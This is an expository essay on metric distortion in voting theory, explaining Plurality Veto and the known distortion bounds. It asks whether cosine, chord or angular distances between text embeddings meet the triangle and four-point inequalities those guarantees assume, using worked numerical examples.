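# Do distances between text embeddings satisfy the assumptions behind metric distortion guarantees?

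## What a metric distortion guarantee promises and what it assumes

In voting theory, metric distortion measures how much a group can lose by choosing from rankings alone. Voters and options are points in a space, and an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. A voting rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options, not the distances, so it may pick an option whose total distance from the voters is larger than necessary. The rule's metric distortion is the largest factor by which that total can exceed the smallest possible total. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the general notion of distortion to Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006 and the metric version to work of 2015. The central result is in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020), which proved that a rule can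 keep the factor to at most 3 for any number of voters and options, and no rule can guarantee a smaller factor without using randomness.

The options in the theorem need not be people. A residents' assembly may have to adopt one of several draft statements, and a company may let its users vote on which of several answers a chatbot should give. When the options are texts, software can measure how far apart they are. These measured distances can be used as the distances in the theorem only if they satisfy its assumptions.

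### A vote over three statements

Suppose five residents must choose one of three statements about their street. Statement A calls for closing it to cars all week, B for closing it at weekends, and C for leaving it open. The residents are the voters and the statements are the candidates. Each candidate has a cost for each voter, a number for how bad that statement would be for that person. The social cost of a candidate is the sum of all the voters' costs for it. Some papers use the average instead, which leaves the ratios between candidates' social costs unchanged. The table gives five ballots and one set of costs consistent with them.

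| Resident | Ranking, best first | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | C, B, A | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | C, B, A | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Social cost | | 25 | 17 | 25 |

The costs are distances on a line with A at 0, B at 4 and C at 10, and the residents at 1, 1, 6, 8 and 9. Every ballot is consistent with these costs, meaning that it ranks the statements from lowest to highest cost. A voter with equal costs for two candidates may rank them either way.

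B is the best choice on these numbers, but whoever counts the ballots does not have them. AIhub's *Plurality veto* (2022), a plain-language article on a rule described below, gives two reasons why most voting systems ask only for a ranking. People find it hard to quantify how much they like something, and some might misstate the strength of their preferences to sway the result.

The same five ballots also fit quite different costs. Let A cost residents 1 and 2 nothing and let B and C cost them 2 each, while residents 3, 4 and 5 care so little that every statement costs them 1. Now A has a social cost of 3 and B a social cost of 7. A rule that picks B on these ballots picks the best candidate in one case and a candidate 7/3 times as costly as the best in the other. Distortion is the worst ratio of this kind:

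distortion of a rule = the largest possible value of SC(winner) / SC(best candidate),

where SC is the social cost and the search for the largest value runs over all ballots and over all costs consistent with them. For a rule that uses chance, the numerator is the expected social cost.

In metric distortion, the cost of a candidate x to a voter v must also be a distance, written d(v,x). Distances are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and they obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Most recent papers allow two different points to be at distance zero, so two paraphrases that suit everyone equally well don't violate the assumptions. Both sets of costs for the street are distances in this sense. In the second set, residents 3, 4 and 5 are at the hub of a wheel with one statement at the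 end of each spoke, and residents 1 and 2 are at the same point as A.

### Texts as points

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the text's embedding. Its developers train it so that related texts receive similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow from the origin of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For example, the two-dimensional embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, here 0.04. It can violate the triangle inequality, although some other distances on the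 same embeddings cannot.

If a voter has also written a text, such as an opinion on the street, the encoder can place it among the candidates, and we can compute a distance d(v,x) from it to each candidate x. These distances resemble the ones in the theorem, but the theorem's d(v,x) is a cost, meaning how bad statement x is for voter v. Nothing in the construction of an encoder ensures that the distance between two texts matches that cost, so we need evidence that it does.

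### Why no deterministic rule can promise less than 3

An example with two candidates shows the limit. Statements A and B are at distance 1 from each other. Half of the voters sit exactly at B, so their distance to A is 1. The other half sit midway, at distance 1/2 from each statement, and happen to rank A first. The vote is tied, but a deterministic rule, one that makes no use of chance, must still name a winner. Suppose the rule names A. The voters' average distance is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 to A and (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 to B, so the winner is on average three times as far from the voters as the loser.

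Breaking the tie in favour of B does not help, because the same ballots also arise when half of the voters sit at A and the rest sit midway. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, works through both cases with one voter on each side and also considers lotteries. A coin toss between A and B has an expected cost of 1/2 in either case, twice the minimum, and no other lottery guarantees a lower ratio on these ballots. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and no randomised rule can guarantee one below 2.

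The loss comes from voters who barely prefer one option to another. Their ballots look the same as those of voters who care a great deal, and in the bad case they all favor the worse option. This can happen even when voters and options lie on a straight line, and it could easily happen with texts. For example, one group might be attached to the second of two drafts, while another slightly prefers the first but would sign either.

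### Plurality Veto and its proof

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *Plurality Veto*, found a simple deterministic rule that attains the factor 3. It runs as follows.

1. Every candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first.
2. The voters come forward one at a time, in a fixed order. Each takes one point away from the candidate they like least among those that still have points.
3. The candidate that loses its last point last is the winner.

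In the street example, A starts with two points, B with one and C with two. Residents 1 and 2 each take a point from C, and residents 3 and 4 each take one from A, leaving only B's point. Resident 5 has to remove it, so B wins even though only one resident ranked it first.

The proof rests on a pairing of voters, which *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) explains by labelling each point with the name of the voter who gave it. When a voter v removes a point, v's partner is the voter u named on it. Every voter gives one point and removes one, so each appears exactly once as v and once as u. The winner still had a point at every veto, and v took a point from the candidate v liked least among those with points left, so v ranks the winner at least as high as u's favourite. In the street example, where B wins, residents 1 and 2 prefer B to C and remove the points that residents 4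 and 5 gave to C. Residents 3 and 4 prefer B to A and remove the points that residents 1 and 2 gave to A. Resident 5 removes the point that resident 3 gave to B itself.

Now let w be the winner, b the candidate with the lowest social cost, and top(u) the favourite of u. For every pair,

d(v,w) ≤ d(v,top(u))
≤ d(v,b) + d(u,b) + d(u,top(u))
≤ d(v,b) + 2d(u,b).

The first line uses the ballots: v ranks w at least as high as top(u), so w is no farther from v than top(u) is. The second line uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance from v to top(u) is at most the length of the route through b and then u. The third line uses the ballots again, because u's favourite is no farther from u than b is. In the sum over all pairs, each voter's distance to b counts once when the voter is v and twice when the voter is u, so SC(w) ≤ 3 × SC(b). This sum requires a common unit because it combines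 different voters' distances.

In the second set of costs on the street, A is best, and the bound limits B's social cost to 3 × 3 = 9. B's actual social cost is 7. Four of the five pairs meet their inequality exactly, so the whole difference comes from resident 5, whose cost for B is 1 while the bound permits 3.

According to Gkatzelis and colleagues, Munagala and Wang showed in 2019 that a candidate with a suitable pairing would have distortion at most 3, but could not prove that such a candidate always exists. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that one does by a long induction, whereas the veto procedure produces the pairing as it runs.

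They also proved a smaller factor for voters with a clear favourite. If every voter is at most α times as far from their favourite as from any other candidate, for some α between 0 and 1, the last line of the chain tightens and the factor becomes 2 + α. This matters for votes over texts in which each participant writes a statement and all the statements are candidates. If each participant is at distance 0 from their own statement, α is 0 and the factor falls to 2.

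Few people will rank a list of fifty statements, but Chen and colleagues show that two rounds of voting are enough to guarantee the factor 3. In the first round, voters each name a favourite. In the second, they rank only the statements that were someone's favourite. More rounds let voters work through shorter lists, but the guaranteed factor rises by 2 with each added round, to 5 with three rounds and 7 with four.

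### The three assumptions

The proof uses these properties of costs and ballots, and each of them is open to test when the candidates are texts.

1. Costs obey the four-point inequality: d(v,x) ≤ d(v,y) + d(v′,y) + d(v′,x) for all voters v and v′ and all candidates x and y.
2. Ballots rank by cost: no voter places a candidate above one that costs that voter less.
3. Costs are in one unit for all voters, and their sum is what the group should keep small.

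The four-point inequality is the only geometric assumption in the argument. It implies that if one voter is content with two statements, no voter can find one of them excellent and the other dreadful. For example, if voter v′ is at distance 1 from both statements A and B, and voter v is at distance 0 from B, then v is at most distance 2 from A. This is a substantive claim about how people disagree, and real disagreements might not satisfy it.

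The four-point form uses only distances between a voter and a candidate. The proof by Gkatzelis and colleagues also uses the distance between two candidates, but the chain above avoids it by going through u. The four-point form is still as strong an assumption as a full metric space. Given any costs that satisfy it, one can define the distance between two voters, or between two candidates, as the length of the shortest route through the known costs, and the inequality guarantees that no route is shorter than the given cost between its endpoints. The guarantee therefore doesn't need distances among the candidate texts, which are the ones an encoder supplies most readily. An encoder could get all of them wrong without harm, as long as it placed each voter correctly relative to each candidate.

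Ranked ballots alone cannot refute the four-point inequality, because any set of rankings is consistent with distances that satisfy it. For example, each voter's distances to the candidates can be set between 1 and 3, increasing down the ballot. The three terms on the right of the inequality then add up to at least 3, and the term on the left is at most 3. Testing the inequality requires a measure of how strongly voters feel, such as ratings.

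The proof assumes that voters rank candidates by distance, nearest first. It uses this assumption twice, once for v's ballot and once for u's, and a single misplaced candidate can break either step. Strategic voting or careless reading of long drafts could misplace one. If d is the distance between embeddings, the assumption implies that a person shown two statements will prefer the one whose embedding is nearer to that person's own position. Researchers can count how often this happens.

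The common unit is the least visible of the three because multiplying all of one voter's costs by ten leaves that voter's ranking unchanged. In the two-candidate example, suppose that the costs of the voters at B are multiplied by k, so that A costs them k instead of 1. The ballots remain tied, but the ratio of the social costs becomes 2k + 1, which is 3 for k = 1 and 21 for k = 10. The theorem still holds only because the four-point inequality rules this case out. With k = 10, A would cost a voter at B 10, but the inequality allows at most 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Shah notes that a common metric already puts all voters' costs on one scale, whereas models without a metric have to impose a scale by some normalisation. An encoder's distances are also on one scale, but that does not settle whether a distance of 0.1 is the same loss for two different people.

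A group might also care more about the person worst served than about the sum of costs. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result of Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy that a distortion of D for the sum implies a distortion of at most D + 2 for a wide class of other ways of combining costs. That class includes the cost to the worst-off voter, so a rule with distortion 3 for the sum has distortion at most 5 for that cost. The result still assumes that costs are distances.

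Cai and colleagues also defend the metric assumption itself. The rule uses only the ballots, so it has to do well in every metric space consistent with them. They read the guarantee less as a model of reality than as a sign that the rule does not behave unreasonably. This is a persuasive reason to prefer one voting rule to another, but it gives less support to the claim that, in a particular vote, the chosen statement has at most three times the cost of the best one. That claim requires those voters' costs to satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately.

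### The known bounds

The first guarantee for a deterministic rule was 5, for Copeland's rule, which picks the candidate that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. It came from the 2015 work that introduced the metric model. Munagala and Wang reached 2 + √5, about 4.236, in 2019, and the factor 3 followed in 2020. Familiar rules do worse. Distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates or voters under plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points by position on the ballot. Under the single transferable vote, it grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A vote over texts therefore gets the factor 3 only if the organisers use a rule designed for it.

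The simplest randomised rule, Random Dictatorship, adopts the favourite of one voter drawn at random. Its factor is 3 − 2/n for n voters, which is hardly better than 3 in a large group. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first rule with a constant factor below 3, which was 2.753. One of the rule's two ingredients is the maximal lottery, which is based on a game where two players each name a candidate and a voter drawn at random decides which of the two wins. The best mixed strategy in this game gives each candidate a probability, and the maximal lottery draws the winner using those probabilities.

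That bound was the best known for more than three years. In 2026 Frank and Ye independently lowered it to 2.5 by mixing the maximal lottery in equal parts with a randomised rule related to Plurality Veto. In August Shah reached 2.1441 with a single lottery from a richer game. In this game, one player draws several candidates, the other names one, and a random voter picks a favourite among them all. Cai and colleagues obtained 2.1248 by generalising this family of games further.

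| Kind of rule | Year | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2015 | No rule can do better | 3 |
| Deterministic | 2015 | Copeland's rule | 5 |
| Deterministic | 2019 | Munagala and Wang's rule | 4.236 |
| Deterministic | 2020 | Plurality Matching, by Gkatzelis and colleagues | 3 |
| Randomised | 2022 | No rule can do better | 2.1126 |
| Randomised | 2023 | Maximal lottery with a second rule, RaDiUS | 2.753 |
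| Randomised | 2026 | Maximal lottery with a randomised veto | 2.5 |
| Randomised | 2026 | Lottery with a random number of draws, by Shah | 2.1441 |
| Randomised | 2026 | Generalised stable lottery, by Cai and colleagues | 2.1248 |

The optimal distortion for randomised rules therefore lies between about 2.1126 and 2.1248. The last upper bound listed in *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) is slightly higher, at 2.13713, which is the value from the first version of the paper by Cai and colleagues. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between upper and lower bounds as closed for deterministic rules and nearly closed for randomised ones.

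Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and a program checks the final inequalities. They also mention a tighter value for their family of rules, about 2.12466, from a write-up without human authors, but their own theorem gives 2.1248. The difference matters little for a vote over texts. All the upper bounds in the table require the costs to be distances and the ballots to follow those distances, so lowering the bound from 3 to 2.12 offers no protection if either assumption fails.

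A randomised bound is also weaker than it looks, because it limits the average over many hypothetical draws, while an assembly that adopts a statement draws once and keeps the result. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any candidate to which the maximal lottery gives a positive probability has a social cost at most 4 + √17 (about 8.12) times that of the best candidate. A group that cannot accept that risk has to use a deterministic rule, for which the best possible factor is 3.

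## Three uses of embeddings in a vote over texts

Embeddings can be used in a vote over texts in three ways. People may rank the texts themselves, while the organisers use embeddings only to picture where everyone stands. Software may fill in each person's ballot by ranking the texts by their embedding distance from something that person wrote. Or the organisers may use distance as a score, for instance to report how close the chosen statement is to the participants' opinions. The guarantee that the distortion theorem provides depends on how the embeddings are used.

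### People rank the texts

The theory was developed for this case. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, call the space of voters and options latent because the voting rule has no access to the distances in it. If the organisers switch encoders, their picture changes, but the ballots and the winner stay the same. The factor of 3 depends on the residents' real costs and their ballots, so the encoder does not affect it.

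Some people will not vote, and Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, worked out how much the guarantee then weakens. If a rule guarantees a factor ℓ for those who voted, and a fraction ε of the population did not vote, the factor for the whole population is at most

ℓ + (ℓ + 1) × ε / (1 − ε).

With ℓ = 3, the factor is 4 when a fifth of the population is absent and 7 when half is. They also proved that a random sample of voters can bring the factor as close to 3 as one likes, with high probability. The required sample size grows with the number of candidates but not with the population. A town that cannot ask everyone to rank statements can therefore ask a random sample and still have a guarantee about real costs.

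The ballots can also yield a better guarantee than 3. A linear program can search all metrics consistent with the ballots for the worst ratio between two candidates' social costs, and a rule can then pick the candidate whose worst ratio is smallest. Anagnostides and colleagues found that for some ballots this ratio is close to 1, while the rule by Gkatzelis and colleagues has a ratio of almost 3. Conversation can add information too. Goel and colleagues model groups of three people who compare two options at a time and choose the one with the lower total distance. Copeland's rule, applied to the results, then has a distortion of at most 2.78. That is below the limit for deterministic rules without deliberation, because the groups' choices reflect how strongly their members feel. This guarantee depends on real groups choosing in this way.

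Polis is an online platform on which participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on those of others. It builds a map of opinion from these votes, as Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) explain in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. Polis finds the few directions in which the votes vary most and groups the participants into clusters. Two participants are close on the map because they voted alike, whatever words they used. The factor 3 does not apply directly because Polis does not collect full rankings. A participant who agrees with one statement and disagrees with another reveals only that they rank the first above the second.

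*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses no geometry. Its standard is the proportional veto core, a concept from 1981. For example, if 30% of the participants all rank the same 70% of the statements above some statement, that statement must not win. Checking this takes only rankings, so it needs neither the four-point inequality nor a common unit of cost. The standard guarantees that a minority can block certain statements, but it doesn't bound the total cost. In the experiments, ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of invented personas, so the results describe how the procedures behave on simulated ballots. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe also count *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) among the work that needs no explicit embedding geometry. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda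 for using text-processing algorithms in collective decisions.

### Why ballots cannot confirm the metric

An analyst cannot tell from ballots whether people's costs are distances, because every set of rankings fits some metric, as the costs between 1 and 3 in the previous section illustrate. Anagnostides and colleagues state this as a proposition and credit it to the 2015 work on the metric model. The analyst therefore learns nothing about the voters by finding a metric that reproduces every ballot.

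The claim can be tested when the space has few dimensions. On a straight line, the middle of three statements is never a voter's last choice, because a voter on either side of it is nearer to it than to the far end. In the street example B is never last, so the ballots fit a line. If a sixth resident wanted the street either properly closed or properly open, and so ranked A first, C second and B last, each of the three statements would be last on somebody's ballot and the ballots would no longer fit any line.

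Any rankings of three statements fit in a plane. This follows from a 2007 theorem by Bogomolnaia and Laslier, which Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) cite in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*. The theorem shows that any rankings of m candidates by n voters fit a Euclidean space whose number of dimensions is at least the smaller of n and m − 1. Strict rankings, which have no ties, can need that many dimensions, as the sixth resident's ballot shows for three statements. Whether this holds for every number of voters and candidates is still open. Zeitlin and Coupette extend the theorem to a wide family of other ways of measuring length. They also cite a growing body of work in which low-dimensional Euclidean space fits preferences poorly, even political ones.

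Fitting any set of rankings of fifty statements takes at most 49 dimensions, and text embeddings have hundreds. Fixing the statements at their embeddings makes the rankings no harder to fit if the analyst can still place the voters freely. Suppose the fifty embeddings are scaled to length one. The order of their distances from a voter's position v then depends only on the fifty products v·x, one for each statement x. If none of the embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, which is usually the case in so many dimensions, the analyst can choose v to give these products any values. The analyst can therefore reproduce every ballot exactly, including ballots filled in at random.

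A real test has to fix the voter's position before anyone looks at the ballot, usually by encoding an anchor text that the voter wrote. Researchers can then rank the texts on the ballot by their distance from the anchor text and count how often this ranking disagrees with the voter's. Even perfect agreement would show only that the distances are in the right order, and their sizes could still be wrong.

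### Software fills in the ballots

The data that Blair, Procaccia and Tambe took from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green contain 607 statements, too many for anyone to rank. Software could rank them all for each participant by embedding distance from an anchor text, and Plurality Veto could then run on these simulated ballots. Its proof would hold if the embedding distances satisfied the four-point inequality, but it would show only that the winner's total embedding distance from the anchor texts is at most three times the smallest possible total.

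Suppose that ten residents all want the street closed to cars at weekends, and each has written something like "Cars should not be in the street at weekends". The candidates are "The street should be closed to cars at weekends" and "The street should not be closed to cars at weekends". The encoder responds mainly to wording and puts every anchor text at distance 0.3 from the first statement and 0.2 from the second. All ten simulated ballots therefore rank the second statement first, and it wins. Its total embedding distance is 2, compared with 3 for the other, so it is the best choice by that measure. But if each resident's real cost is 1 for the closure and 9 for its rejection, the winner's social cost is 90 and the other statement's is 10. Raising the cost of rejection increases the ratio between them without limit but does not change the embedding distances.

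The bound is also unnecessary here. Anagnostides and colleagues remark that finding the candidate with the lowest social cost would be trivial given the voters' distances, and software that derives ballots from distances already has them. For the 222 participants and 607 statements from Bowling Green, the software would have to add up about 135,000 distances. The statement with the smallest total has a ratio of exactly 1 in embedding distance, and a voting rule that sees only the rankings can at best match that.

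A distortion bound is useful only when there is a reason to replace distances with rankings. Privacy can be such a reason, though saving people effort is not when software does the ranking. Each participant's own device could encode the anchor text, rank the statements and send only the ranking, so that the organisers never see the text. The factor 3 then limits how much worse the result can be than if the organisers had the distances, but only as measured by embedding distance.

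The organisers might also trust the order of the distances but not their sizes. They may believe that a person prefers a statement at distance 0.2 to one at 0.3 without believing that the second is 50% worse, or that a distance of 0.2 is equally bad for two different people. If every simulated ballot matches the ranking that the person would have given, the theorem's factor of 3 applies to the residents' real costs, provided that those costs are distances. The encoder therefore only has to get the order right for each person, but in the weekend example it got the order wrong. How often encoders get it right is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

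*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) assumes much more than a correct order. It studies how to choose a representative set of model responses for a sampled population, and it assumes that a person's reward for a response equals the cosine of the angle between a vector for the person and a vector for the response. Under that assumption, a set of responses is representative in terms of rewards exactly when it is representative in terms of embeddings. One of the proofs adds up angles of β, β and 2β to show that certain responses give each member of a group a reward of at least cos(4β), which is about 0.77 for β = 10 degrees. The proof doesn't show whether a person would be happy with a response at 0.77, because it assumes the link between cosines and satisfaction.

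Generative social choice also simulates preferences, but with a language model. Participants describe their views in a survey, and the method produces a small set of statements to represent them. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives a procedure that provably yields a representative set, assuming perfect answers to certain queries. In practice, language models answer the queries, which include predicting how much participants would like newly written statements. So the proof, like a distortion bound on simulated ballots, covers real preferences only as far as the predictions are correct.

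*Generative Social Choice* (2023) tested directly how well the five statements its method had produced on abortion represented people. A separate sample of participants rated how well each statement represented them, and the researchers matched 20 participants to each statement to maximize the average rating. That average was 5.31, where 5 means "excellently" and 6, the top of the scale, means "exceptionally". Only one participant felt less than "well" represented. The average is slightly inflated because the matching used the same ratings that were then averaged. But the ratings are people's own judgments, so errors in the model's predictions could not have raised them.

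The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses simulated and real ballots to turn the opinions of a group's members into a statement of common ground. According to Chooi and colleagues, a language model drafts 16 statements, a proxy model ranks them on behalf of each member, and the Schulze rule, which works from head-to-head majorities, selects one. Four such runs produce four statements. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner. A distortion bound for this last round would compare the winner only with the best of those four. If the proxies eliminated a better statement from the 64 drafts by ranking it too low, the bound would not include that loss.

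### Distance as a score

Organisers can score an outcome by measuring its embedding distance from the participants' texts. The calculation requires no ballots and works however the group reached the outcome. When people have cast the ballots, the distortion theorem gives no bound on this score, because their ballots follow their own preferences rather than the embedding distances. In the weekend example, the residents would have chosen the closure, even though that statement has the worse score. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the vote had gone wrong.

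De and colleagues (2026) use embeddings in this way to audit slates of questions in online deliberations, according to Blair, Procaccia and Tambe. The audit checks for justified representation, which roughly means that every sufficiently large group with a common interest has a question that serves it. It measures a question's utility to a participant by the cosine similarity of question embeddings. This may be safer for questions than for statements. Similarity of topic is a poor guide to which of two opposed statements people would sign, but it could be a fair guide to which questions they want on the slate, because two people on opposite sides of a dispute may well want the same question answered.

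*Generating consensus and dissent on massive discussion platforms with a semantic-vector model* (2026) uses the same score to measure consensus and to generate it. The model places participants' responses on a square grid, encodes them as vectors of 256 to 1,024 numbers and measures consensus by the products of neighbouring vectors. It then replaces responses using only this local information. With one setting, every cell ends up with the same response, and with the opposite setting, unlike responses alternate in a checkerboard. "Consensus" here means that the grid holds similar texts, and the measure does not include whether the participants would accept the response that spread.

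Tessler and colleagues used embeddings only after the vote, to study their results. They encoded the members' opinions and tried to predict the winning statement's embedding as a mixture of the opinions' embeddings. Chooi and colleagues report that minority opinions had a non-negligible weight in the mixture, but object that this holds only on average across the experiments. A different encoder might give different weights, but it could not have changed which statement won.

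A method can also use embeddings to determine which statements are close together and people's approvals to score regions of opinion. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a region instead of a single winning statement. It reduces the embeddings of statements to positions on one axis and assumes that each person approves of everything within some interval of that axis. A statement's net agreement is the number of people who approve of it minus the number who don't, so if 70 of 100 people approve, it is 40. The method picks the interval whose sampled statements have the highest total net agreement. A topic on which people wrote many statements therefore counts for more.

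This method assumes that each voter has an approval interval on the axis, and votes can contradict that assumption. If the three statements about the street are ordered A, B, C, a resident who approves of A and C but not B has no such interval. The experiments do not test the assumption, because their 100 voters are simulated and were each given an interval.

A score requires more of an embedding than a simulated ballot does, because it adds up distances across people. Even if the embedding orders the statements correctly for every participant, the total can favor the wrong statement when the same distance means a mild regret for one person and a serious loss for another. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe mainly evaluated whether embeddings order statements correctly for each participant, and they name the calibration of absolute distances as a limitation of their work. They also advise against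 basing binding decisions on an embedding of preferences.

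## Which embedding distances obey the triangle inequality

Several formulas turn the angle θ between two embeddings into a distance. The table compares four of them on embeddings at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. If a formula obeys the triangle inequality, the distance from 0 to 90 degrees is at most the sum of the distances from 0 to 45 and from 45 to 90.

| Distance | Formula | 0° to 90°, direct | 0° to 90°, through 45° | Triangle inequality |
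|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | 2 sin(θ/2) | 1.414 | 1.531 | always holds |
| Angular | θ | 90° | 90° | always holds |
| Cosine | 1 − cos θ | 1 | 0.586 | can fail |
| Squared Euclidean, for embeddings of length one | 2 − 2 cos θ | 2 | 1.172 | can fail |

Chord distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings scaled to length one, so it inherits the triangle inequality from Euclidean space. Angular distance is the length of the shortest path between the same two points along the surface of the unit sphere, which equals the angle between the embeddings in radians. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric Distances Derived from Cosine Similarity and Pearson and Spearman Correlations*, trace its triangle inequality to Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid proved that when three plane angles form a solid angle, the sum of any two is greater than the third. His result applies to embeddings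 with any number of dimensions because any three vectors fit in a three-dimensional space.

Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality because it grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small. It is 0.015 at 10 degrees and 0.060 at 20 degrees, so the distance across 20 degrees is about twice the sum of two 10-degree steps. Van Dongen and Enright give the general rule that an increasing function of a metric is also a metric if it is zero at zero and bends downwards everywhere, as 2 sin(θ/2) does. A function of the angle that bends upwards near zero, as 1 − cos θ does, violates the triangle inequality somewhere.

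Squared Euclidean distance also violates the triangle inequality, even for points on a line. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the example of the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4 but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. For embeddings of length one, squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both violate the inequality on the same texts. Taking the square root of either one restores the inequality. Geraci and Pellegrini (2007), in *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval*, point out that the square root of cosine distance is a metric. It equals the Euclidean distance between the length-one embeddings divided by √2.

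Euclidean distance is a metric whether or not the embeddings have length one, but when their lengths differ, it can rank texts differently from cosine distance. For a voter at (1, 0), the text at (1, 1) is at Euclidean distance 1 and the text at (3, 0) is at distance 2. By cosine distance, the text at (3, 0) is nearer because it points in the same direction as the voter.

Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality only for some sets of texts. If the embeddings are scaled to unit length, the distance from x to y exceeds the sum of the distances from x to z and from z to y exactly when the triangle formed by the tips of the three vectors has an angle of more than 90 degrees at z. Three embeddings at right angles to one another form an equilateral triangle, and the inequality holds easily because each cosine distance is 1 and any two add up to 2. It fails when one text lies roughly between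 two others, as a compromise might.

Cosine distance also violates the four-point inequality, the form that the distortion theorem requires. For example, if voter v is at 0 degrees, candidate y at 30, voter v′ at 60 and candidate x at 90, then d(v,x) is 1, but d(v,y), d(v′,y) and d(v′,x) are each 0.134 and add up to only 0.402. Chord and angular distance always satisfy the four-point inequality because it follows from applying the triangle inequality twice.

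In the literature on similarity search, "four-point property" has a different meaning, which is that any four points fit into ordinary three-dimensional space with all six distances intact (*Hilbert Exclusion*, Connor, Cardillo and colleagues, 2016). Chord distance has this property, but angular distance does not. If four embeddings lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, the points at 90 and 270 would both have to sit at the midpoint between the other two, yet they are 180 degrees apart. This difference between the distances does not change the worst case for a vote. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) notes that the lower bound of 3 already arises with two candidates on a line, and a short arc of the sphere is almost a line under either distance.

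### What one similarity implies about another

Although cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, cosine similarities do constrain one another. Schubert starts from the angles, where the inequality holds, and takes the cosine of both sides. With s(x,y) for the cosine similarity of x and y, the result is

s(x,y) ≥ s(x,z) × s(z,y) − √[(1 − s(x,z)²) × (1 − s(z,y)²)].

Changing the minus sign in that expression to a plus gives an upper bound. Schubert wanted to speed up search, since a program that knows two of the similarities can often rule out a text without computing the third. The bound is as tight as possible, because three arrows in a plane attain it. A bound derived from chord distance is looser, by as much as 0.5 when both known similarities are 0.5.

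If two statements each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a third, Schubert's inequality allows their similarity to each other to be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If cosine distance obeyed the triangle inequality, their similarity would be at least 0.6.

For the four-point case, we can add three angles instead of two. If a voter v′ has a similarity of 0.9 to both x and y, and another voter v has a similarity of 0.9 to y, the three angles are 25.8 degrees each and add up to 77.5 degrees. The similarity between v and x may therefore be as low as 0.22, which is a cosine distance of 0.78. The four-point inequality would limit that distance to 0.3. High similarities along a chain of voters and statements therefore only weakly constrain the similarity between its two ends.

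### The same ballots but a different best statement

Cosine, chord and angular distance all increase with the angle between two embeddings, so they rank the candidates in the same order for every voter. Van Dongen and Enright call this property ordinal equivalence. If software fills in the ballots using any of these distances, the ballots are the same, and any voting rule that uses only rankings elects the same winner.

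Switching distances can still change which candidate is best, meaning which has the smallest total distance to the voters. Take two voters at 0 and 90 degrees, with candidate A at 0 and candidate B at 45. As the table above shows, A is best by chord distance (1.414 against 1.531), the two tie by angle, and B is best by cosine distance (0.586 against 1).

Cosine distance favours B because it charges disproportionately for a long distance. More generally, the total cosine distance from n voters to a candidate x, with all embeddings of length one, is

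n − x · (sum of the voters' embeddings).

The best candidate by cosine distance is the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the voters' combined embedding. Every voter affects that direction, including those in a minority. Under chord or angular distance, the best candidate is more like a median, which a majority can determine regardless of the other voters' positions.

Suppose three voters are at 0 degrees and two are at 90, with candidate A at 0 degrees and candidate B at 45. A majority ranks A first, and Plurality Veto elects A. Whether A is the best candidate depends on which distance we use, even though the embeddings and votes stay the same. By chord distance, A's total distance to the voters is 2.83 and B's is 3.83, so A is best. By cosine distance, A's total is 2 and B's is 1.46, so B is best and A's total is 37% higher.

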